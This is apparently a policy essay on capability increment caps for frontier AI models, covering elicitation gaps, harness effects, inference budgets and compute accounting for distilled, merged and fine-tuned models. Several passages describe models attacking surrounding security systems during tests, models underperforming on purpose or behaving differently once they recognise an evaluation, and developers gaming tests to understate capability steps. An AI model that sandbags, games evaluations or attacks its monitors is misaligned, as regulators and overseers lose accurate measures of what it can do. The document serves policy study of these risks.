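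The evidence became clearer over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra found and used two further, previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September.

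A rule that allowed each generation to advance by one of OpenAI's levels would have permitted the step from Sol to Astra. A finer cap on hacking ability could have prohibited it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did | Cap applied to internal use | Cap applied to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | It had no model to test | Permission depends on a forecast | No decision yet |
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that lacked stronger controls | Depends on who must prove what | No decision yet |
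| 28 August | It restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra | The run waits until testers settle Astra's level | No decision yet |
| 1 September | It assigned the Critical level | Breach, so normal internal use stops | Breach, so release stops |
| 3 September | It released Astra | The breach continues | OpenAI breaks the rule |

The entry for 7 August depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that its model complies, a finding of "cannot rule out" is enough to stop all but isolated testing. If the regulator has to show a breach, work continues for another 25 days. Putting the burden on the developer is safer, but it gives the developer less reason to report doubts early. Lighter consequences for developers that promptly report a possible breach could offset this.

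OpenAI's policy allowed the release because it takes safeguards into account as well as capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that those safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In another test, each model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. A cap on capability alone would have held back Astra and left Sol in use, even though Sol did worse on both tests. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and its chief scientist expects future models to become better at recognising when they are being tested.

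The rule would also have to specify which version of Astra it covers. OpenAI's published hacking scores come from the version it gives to approved defenders, and the ordinary version refuses more requests. Astra might have fallen within the cap if only the ordinary version had been measured, even though both versions have the same underlying capabilities and an attacker could get past the refusals.

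In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra its most capable widely deployed model on 3 September. By 19 November, *AI #195* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among the company's new models. If OpenAI had been required to subtract Astra's excess over the limit from the allowance for its next step, it would have had at most 77 days to measure that excess before the smaller allowance applied.

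## Elicitation gaps

The same finished model can get very different scores depending on the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of inference compute that testers choose. Testers may also fine-tune a copy before testing it. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can already do through these choices. An elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it would have reached with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration. An increment limit compares two capability claims, so an error in either one changes the size of the measured step.

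### Three meanings of capability

A model's capability can mean its score under a standard setup, the best score anyone has obtained so far, or the best score anyone could ever obtain with the same weights.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Under the standard rules, a model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of inference and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different software, and Astra solved three more. The cheapest solutions to those three cost $363, $405 and $617, so the standard budget was not far short. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run.

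| Meaning | Astra's result | Use in a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Score under a standard set-up | 2 of 68 | Others can repeat it, but it may be far too low |
| Best score so far | 5 of 68 | Closer to what a determined user could do, but it depends on how hard people have tried |
| Best achievable score | At least 5 of 68 | Closest to the danger, but nobody can measure it |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had solutions by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not show that Astra could have solved 17.

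A new tool may still raise a model's score when more attempts appear to have stopped helping. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 on an earlier set of problems solved only one that no other run had solved. But ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system did.

A cap can use standard scores if both models have similar elicitation gaps. Let S be a model's standard score, A its best achievable score and e the gap between them. Then

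A(new) − A(reference) = [S(new) − S(reference)] + [e(new) − e(reference)]

The last bracket is the error in the measured step. It is zero if the gaps are equal, however large they are. If the new model has the larger gap, the standard test understates the step.

### Two Astra scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it uses compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It published both scores on the day Astra launched.

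The main difference was the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools and carries out its actions. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model selects which written notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces earlier material in long conversations with a summary.

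OpenAI had already found that these features mattered when it investigated the low scores of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same pattern.

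| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points higher at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness, and it cost less to run. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did much worse with low reasoning effort than with none. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so chance may explain some of this.

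The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely spread comparison was between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, and admits that The Next Web's own coverage repeated it. The two scores came from different harnesses. The next table shows how much the pairing matters.

| Sol's score | Astra's score | Apparent step |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8%, Standard | 62.7%, Standard | 54.9 points |
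| 38.3%, OpenAI's features | 99.9%, OpenAI's features | 61.6 points |
| 7.8%, Standard | 99.9%, OpenAI's features | 92.1 points |
| 38.3%, OpenAI's features | 62.7%, Standard | 24.4 points |

The 38.3 percent comes from the public games and the other scores from a restricted set, so the rows that use it are only rough. Still, the two matched pairs differ by about 7 points and the two mismatched pairs by 68. For the size of the step, it matters more that both models use the same kind of harness than which harness it is. (Astra's 99.9 percent leaves almost no room for improvement, so the second row may understate the step.)

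To judge how dangerous a model is, a regulator needs the higher figure. Any developer who uses OpenAI's programming interface can use its context features, so a test without them measures a weaker system than customers can build. A cap should therefore be based on a comparison of both models running with the best general-purpose features their providers offer, with the Standard result kept as a check.

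ARC Prize preferred a minimal harness because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, without the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a handcrafted harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. It is reasonable to exclude such aids from a measure of general ability, but the same reasoning doesn't justify excluding them from a test of hacking, because an attacker would be satisfied with a system that works on one target.

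### Davidson's compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements that people add after a model's initial training. They compared each one with the extra training compute that would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well as the improved one. In one example, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, fine-tuned as a checker, chose the best. This method let a model with 6 billion parameters outperform one with 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain (C′/C) was more than 26.

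| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on one benchmark | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
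| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on one benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on one benchmark | None | About 80 times |

Most of the improvements studied helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. A cap that limits each new model to twice the training compute of the last would allow only a fourfold increase over two generations. On those tasks, a customer could therefore improve a finished model more than its developer could by adding compute for two generations under the cap.

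Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are uncertain. They relied on published results from other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own methods. A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test. Combining several improvements probably yields less than the product of their separate gains.

The figures also describe models from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so some improvements that once had to be added later are already in the released model. Regulators should not apply the 2023 multiples to current models, but they still face the problem that many more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

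### Larger inference budgets

The more recent *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by AISI researchers, measures the effect of inference compute directly. The researchers gave frontier models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Their set-up summarised a model's earlier work when the conversation grew long and let the model submit answers repeatedly. The gains varied greatly by benchmark.

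| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Enlarged limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

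The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot. The gains on software tasks are small partly because the usual limits were already generous.

For an increment limit, the difference in what each generation gains from a larger budget matters more than the average gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate what newer models can do. In the earlier formula, this means e(new) is often larger than e(reference). If a larger budget adds 2 points to the reference model's score and 9 to the new model's, a measured step of 4 points becomes 11.

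Feedback also affects the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 without it. A hacking test should probably provide this feedback because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but a test of advice whose results take months to appear probably shouldn't.

### Unchanged weights, a larger step

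A model can fall below a capability cap at release and exceed it a year later without any change to its weights, because people learn to use it better. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July. NVIDIA later connected the same model to its own agent system and completed all 183 levels of the public games, for a score of 100 percent. The system keeps memory across conversations, and a supervising program redirects the agent when it stops making progress.

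NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measurement of what its system added, because the games, the reasoning setting and much of the test set-up also differed. But the result shows that another company can raise a model's performance far above its release score without any work by the model's developer.

Whether this counts as a breach depends on how the rule treats the reference model. Suppose the limit is 5 points, the reference model scores 150 and the new model scores 154 at release. A year later, a better harness raises the new model to 158 and the reference model to 151. The step is now 8 points if the rule keeps the old reference score and 7 if it retests both models, both over the limit. If the harness had instead raised both models by 4 points, a retest would still have given a step of 4, and the new model would have stayed within the limit while becoming more dangerous.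 An increment limit restricts the difference between models, so it does not stop better elicitation from raising all their scores.

### How a cap rewards uneven testing

Without a cap, developers usually want their new models to score as high as possible. For example, OpenAI reported 99.9 percent rather than 62.7 percent in Astra's launch announcement. An increment limit gives developers a reason to want a low score for the new model and a high score for the reference model.

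Suppose again that the limit is 5 points. When testers treat both models the same way, the reference model scores 150 and the new one 158, so the gap exceeds the limit by 3 points. The developer could give the new model a small token budget, which lowers its score by 2 points, and retest the reference model with a better harness, which raises its score by 2. The measured gap would then be 4 points, which is within the limit.

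| Test conditions | Reference model | New model | Reported step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 150 | 158 | 8 | Fails |
| Weak for the new model | 150 | 156 | 6 | Fails |
| Strong for the reference model | 152 | 158 | 6 | Fails |
| Both changes | 152 | 156 | 4 | Passes |

If s is the step under equal conditions, u is what the new model loses and v is what the reference model gains, then

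reported step = s − u − v

The developer can therefore take a step of d + u + v, or 9 points here, and report only 5. If it does this every time, its models advance by 45 points in five generations instead of 25. Every score it reports still comes from a real test.

Something similar can happen without a cap. The Next Web reports that Fortune found OpenAI had changed several scores on its launch page after publication. One of Sol's hacking scores rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. OpenAI said it was investigating whether to reverse the change. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to make Astra's lead look smaller, but under an increment limit the revision would have allowed a successor to score 6 points higher.

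A regulator can partly check the scores a developer reports against its marketing. If the developer tells customers that its model scores 99.9 percent, the regulator can refuse to accept a score of 62.7 percent. The developer can avoid this check by publishing fewer scores, and it may publish none for a model that only its own staff use.

### Models that recognise tests

A developer could also train a model to underperform when tested. AI Futures Project says developers might do this in response to regulation, especially on tests of a model's ability to do AI research.

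A model might also behave differently in tests, without its developer intending it, if it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model underperforms when it recognises a test, a bigger budget or a better harness may not reveal its full ability. If newer models recognise tests more often than older ones, as OpenAI's chief scientist expects, the measured step from one model to the next could shrink even as the real step grows.

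A model may recognise a test and still perform at its full ability, so recognition alone does not make a score wrong. A regulator would have to find out whether, and by how much, recognition changes each of the two models' scores.

### Budgets, outside testers, margins and retests

One remedy is to write the test conditions into the rule. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of inference budgets and comparing generations at matching ones. A cap could then require

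m(new, B) − m(reference, B) ≤ d

at every tested budget B. Results at small budgets show what ordinary users could do, and results at large ones show what a well-funded group could do. The rule would still miss gains beyond the largest budget, which is a real problem for hacking tests where scores are still rising at the limit.

Equal budgets also affect models differently. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), six models used between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens on average when they had ample room, and tighter limits reduced their accuracy at very different rates. The researchers simulated those limits after the models had answered, so models that knew about a limit might have adapted. If the budget is in dollars, models with cheaper tokens can use more of them. For example, $300 buys two and a half times as many tokens from Sol as from Astra. Testers may also exceed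 the budget. ARC Prize's policy sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, but every Astra run in its table cost more.

Outside testers would remove much of the developer's control over u and v, provided the same team tests both models. They also need permission to fine-tune them. If a little training on a task makes the score leap, the model may have had the ability all along. AI Futures Project thinks such fine-tuning, together with automated audits of the developer's research, would probably expose deliberate underperformance. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and testers cannot always tell which has happened. If the score doesn't rise, they may simply have trained the model badly, since outsiders know less about it than its developer does. (Whether the fine-tuned copy is itself a new model is a separate question.)

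A safety margin allows for whatever the testers miss. If the new model's elicitation gap might exceed the reference model's by as much as g, the rule can require

measured step ≤ d − g

As a related precaution, Davidson and colleagues suggest triggering protective measures below the level that developers consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time.

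Nobody knows how large g should be. If g is larger than d, a model can pass only by scoring lower than its reference. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. A margin for that variation alone could use up much of a tight limit. Developers' policies provide little help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 25 percent for explaining how it allows for improvements after training. The reviewers wanted to know which improvements the company had tested and how it had forecast later ones.

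Retesting replaces some of that guesswork with evidence. A regulator could repeat the tests every few months, and sooner if someone publishes a much better harness. It should retest both models, because retesting only the reference model could make the new model's advance look smaller than it is, which the developer might want. The regulator therefore needs access to the old model for as long as the new one is in use, even if the developer would rather retire it.

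A retest can find a breach only after customers have had the stronger system for some time. The developer can then restrict access, limit token budgets or block certain tools, but it cannot do this for copies of the weights that others have downloaded. A model with downloadable weights should therefore have to leave a larger safety margin before release.

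## Distilled, merged and fine-tuned models

A tester who fine-tunes a copy of a model to draw out its abilities creates a new set of weights. Companies do the same on a much larger scale when they build products from existing models. A model made from existing ones is called a derivative model, and an increment limit has to specify whether it counts as a new generation. Besides fine-tuning, the main methods of making one are distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and merging, which combines the weights of several models.

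Some derivatives only approach the ability of the best model they came from. They can make dangerous abilities available to more people or on cheaper hardware, but they don't advance the frontier. Others surpass every parent, which advances the frontier if one of those parents was the best model anywhere.

### Distillation

In distillation, the existing model is called the teacher and the new one is called the student. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the original method, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Developers now often have the teacher write answers and then fine-tune the student on them. A customer can do this without access to the teacher's weights or probabilities.

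Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 samples produced with R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. One of them was a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. For comparison, the researchers separately trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without R1's samples.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
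|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The student came close to its teacher's performance but never passed it. Training it also took very little compute. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them would take 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 0.02 percent of R1's pretraining compute. Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning varies, though. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, in which distillation led by less than 2 points on average, compared with 13 points in DeepSeek's case.

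A student can improve further if its developer keeps training it. Guo and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning after distillation, although they expected it to help substantially. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a good start, and that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. It is therefore quite possible for a distilled model to overtake its teacher later.

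### Merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average:

θ(new) = λ × θ₁ + (1 − λ) × θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the first parent's share of the average. Averaging works mainly when the parents have the same design and come from the same pretrained model.

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used a more elaborate method to merge a Japanese-language model with two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral-7B. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the parents scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 percent, and the merged model scored 52.0 percent. An answer counted only if it was correct and its reasoning was in Japanese, so each parent lacked something that another could supply. GPT-4 scored 78.8 percent, so the merged model did not advance the frontier.

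The researchers did no further training. A search program tried 1,000 merge settings and kept the one that did best on 1,069 other problems. Assuming 500 tokens per answer, the search would have taken about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The Japanese parent's extra pretraining on 100 billion tokens took more than 500 times as much compute. But the settings mattered greatly, since merges of the same three parents with standard settings scored 4.4 and 35.2 percent.

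Gains are usually smaller when the parents have similar skills. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) averaged models that specialise in calling software tools, and the merged model scored 80.7 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for the best parent. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merges of independently fine-tuned models could beat the base model and every parent, but generally by less than 1 percent. *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging one specialist per task as less relevant to frontier models, which are already generalists, than to the many specialised open models.

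### Fine-tuning

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The table gives scores in Cursor's own harness.

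| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the parent) | 36.0% | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 66.5% | 76.8% |

Composer 2 beat its parent, Kimi K2.5, on all three tests but did not beat the best model of the time. Part of the gain may come from elicitation, because Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness it used for the tests. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's.

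Fine-tuning can also use a lot of compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that starts from the same Kimi checkpoint as its predecessor but trains on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute budget went to additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, on besthub.dev, attributes the other 15 percent to the Kimi models. If that is right, the fine-tuning used almost six times as much compute as the model it started from, whereas the largest ordinary case Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 used 14 percent as much. A rule that treats fine-tuning as a minor adjustment would leave out most of Composer 2.5's training.

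### A compute ledger for distillation

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of distillation, with optional terms for the teacher. Counting two operations per parameter for each token the teacher processes, it becomes

C ≈ 6 × N(S) × D(S) + a × 2 × N(T) × D(S) + b × 6 × N(T) × D(T)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, with S for the student and T for the teacher. a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's inference and training compute to count toward the student's total.

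Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the student took 10^24. If the teacher is 20 times as large as the student and processes every token the student trains on, the teacher's inference adds 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The ledger compares the student with two possible reference models: the teacher, and a smaller company's last model, which took 10^25 FLOP.

| What counts toward the student | Student's total, in FLOP | Ratio to the teacher | Ratio to the smaller company's last model |
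|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Also the teacher's inference | 7.7 × 10^24 | 0.015 | 0.8 |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 5.8 × 10^25 | 0.12 | 5.8 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 5.1 × 10^26 | 1.02 | 51 |

A company that distils its own best model stays within a cap of 2 under every convention. Whether a company that distils someone else's model stays within the cap depends on the convention. A fractional charge makes sense when a teacher has many students. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the teacher generates each dataset once and students of several sizes reuse it. But a developer could lower each student's share by declaring students it hardly uses.

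In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) say regulators should count the teacher model's training, because leaving it out creates a "distillation loophole". For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 omits the training of R1, from which DeepSeek partly distilled V3.

Full inheritance closes that loophole, but it assigns a tiny student as much compute as a large one, even though the tiny one may be far less capable. It also inflates the next reference. If the smaller company registers its student at 5.1 × 10^26, a cap of 2 then allows it a run of 10^27, a thousand times the compute it used on the student.

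Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to make free, open resources, because records of their development are often inconsistent and their capabilities are already available to everyone. They suggest still counting this compute if the developer itself released the resource within about six months before starting the new model, since otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model to leave its compute out of the count. The exemption is reasonable for a reporting threshold, but in an increment limit measured from each developer's own last model, it would let a small company fine-tune an open model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and declare only 10^24 FLOP.

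### A compute ledger for merging

For a merged model, suppose two parents share a base that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and each received 10^25 more in fine-tuning.

| Convention | Merged model's total, in FLOP | Ratio to either parent |
|---|---|---|
| Add the parents' totals | 1.02 × 10^27 | 2.0 |
| Take the largest parent | 5.1 × 10^26 | 1.0 |
| Count each training run once | 5.2 × 10^26 | 1.02 |

Adding the parents' totals counts the base twice, so the merge uses up a whole doubling without any new training. The merged model then serves as a reference for a successor of 2 × 10^27. The 2023 proposal for a growth target of 0.2 OOMs a year added footprints in this way. Taking only the largest parent's total undercounts instead, because merging ten specialists adds no more to the total than merging two.

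Counting each run once avoids both problems and also works for circular ancestry. R1 starts from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and the finished V3 learned partly from R1, so a rule that added up the compute of a model's ancestors would count the base twice.

### Derivatives under a cap on loss or capability

A cap on pretraining loss would apply to some derivatives. Cursor found that Composer 2's loss on the company's own code fell steadily during continued pretraining, so the cap would have restricted that stage but not the model's reinforcement learning. In an experiment on a smaller model, lower loss during continued pretraining correlated with better results after reinforcement learning.

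Under a capability cap, the regulator scores a new model, such as Cursor's Composer 2, without considering which models it came from or how it was made. The size of the measured advance still depends on the reference model. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scores 25.3 points above Kimi K2.5, 17.1 above Cursor's previous model and 2.6 below GPT-5.4.

The number of models makes testing difficult. Akiba and colleagues' search produced 1,000 candidates for a single merge, and any of them could in principle have been unusually capable. A regulator could require a short test for every derivative that someone releases or deploys, and a full test for any that scores above its best parent. The short test should always cover the most dangerous fields. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of each near-identical version. Testing one member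 of a family saves effort, but it won't detect when a small amount of fine-tuning changes what another member can do.

### Many small steps

A developer can also advance through a series of modest updates, each within the limit. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 points, GPT-5.2 at 153.8, GPT-5.4 at 156.2 and GPT-5.5 at 158.6. No step exceeds 5 points, but together they add 8.6 points in about eight months. The table compares an ordinary per-generation cap with three fixes, all with a limit of 5 points.

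| Point of comparison | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous model | 3.8, passes | 2.4, passes | 2.4, passes |
| The best model on a fixed date (GPT-5) | 3.8, passes | 6.2, fails | 8.6, fails |
| The last model to pass a full review | 3.8, passes | 6.2, fails unless GPT-5.2 has had a review | 4.8 after that review, passes |
| The developer's best model a year earlier (no higher than GPT-5) | At least 3.8 | At least 6.2, fails | At least 8.6, fails |

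A fixed reference date is easy to understand and hard to evade, but until someone resets it, the rule is an ordinary ceiling with the same risk of an overhang.

Cumulative counting measures the total gain since the last full review. In the example, OpenAI could have reached GPT-5.5 by submitting GPT-5.2 for review on the way. Cumulative counting best fits the purpose of an increment limit because it guarantees a review before the total gain exceeds 5 points. The regulator should compare the newest model directly with the last reviewed one, because testing each small step separately and adding the results would also add up the errors.

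A yearly limit doesn't require anyone to define a generation. It should cover any twelve-month period, because a calendar-year limit would let a developer gain 5 points in December and another 5 in January. A yearly limit alone does not restrict the size of a single step, so a regulator could combine it with cumulative counting.

### Continuous updates and old weights

Some models may have no clear generations. Suppose a company keeps training a model while customers use it, and the model gains 0.1 points a day. No daily change would break the limit or show up in a test, yet the model would gain 36.5 points in a year. Under cumulative counting, the company would have to stop on day 50 and submit a fixed copy for review.

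Companies already use the technology for such updates internally. After every training step in Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor sent new weights to the machines running the model. It also tested selected checkpoints in a copy of its production software. A rule could require developers to run such checkpoint tests for models in public use too, and to keep the last reviewed version for comparison.

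Running an existing model in a new harness adds no training compute and creates no new model to trace, so a regulator can address the change only by retesting. If the developer then trains the model on records of its work in that harness, that training is fine-tuning and should be recorded in the ledger.

### A rival's model distilled without permission

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regard such use as a breach of their terms of service. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six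 Chinese companies of similar campaigns. China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The student's step is the same size whether or not the teacher's owner permitted the distillation. Distilling without permission does make the ledger harder to apply, because the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher's training used and has a strong reason to hide the connection. As the think tank CNAS (2026) points out, the teacher's owner also supplies the compute that generates the answers, so that compute does not appear in the student developer's records. A rule that counts the teacher's compute toward the student's total would in practice apply mainly to companies that disclose using a teacher.

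ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that distillation gives Chinese developers about 6.5 months of progress. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that is about 7.6 points, more than a whole permitted step. The estimate rests on little evidence, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls most distillation rather benign processing of existing data and says the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects. A capability cap measured from the developer's own last model would catch a large gain whichever view is right. If the cap is measured from the best model anywhere, a student model that only catches up complies.

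### An open model modified by strangers

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot control what others build from them. Responsibility for the resulting models can become complicated. For example, Alibaba trained the base model for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, and DeepSeek supplied the teacher and did the fine-tuning.

Whoever modifies a model is best placed to test the result, so the rule should normally apply to them. Cursor could easily run the tests, but a hobbyist who merges two models on a home computer probably could not, and possibly no one else would know that the merged model exists. The original developer could allow for this before release by fine-tuning a copy in the ways outsiders are likely to try and counting the best result as the model's score. Composer 2's 25-point gain on CursorBench suggests that a narrow margin for later gains would often be too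 small, although few outsiders have Cursor's resources.

### Evidence of ancestry

Developers do not always disclose which model they started from. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, the Moonshot model it was built on, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports. Within a day, Moonshot confirmed the connection and said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor named the base model of Composer 2.5 at launch. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that auditors can check, which would make it riskier for developers to leave out a base model.

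Weights are probably the best evidence of fine-tuning and merging. An inspector who has a model and its suspected source can compare their weights, and close similarity across billions of them is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Heavy retraining could weaken the resemblance. Distillation into a student built on a different base model leaves no such resemblance, because the student learns from the teacher's text without copying its weights.

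The owner of a teacher model can search its usage records for signs of distillation. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic relied on internet addresses, request data and technical details of the accounts, but could not precisely quantify how much the models of the labs it accused had gained. Such records show who sent the requests, but they don't show which model was trained on the answers. Proxy services hide the real customer, and Tom's Hardware reports that some developers buy logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. The owner can hardly distinguish those conversations from normal use.

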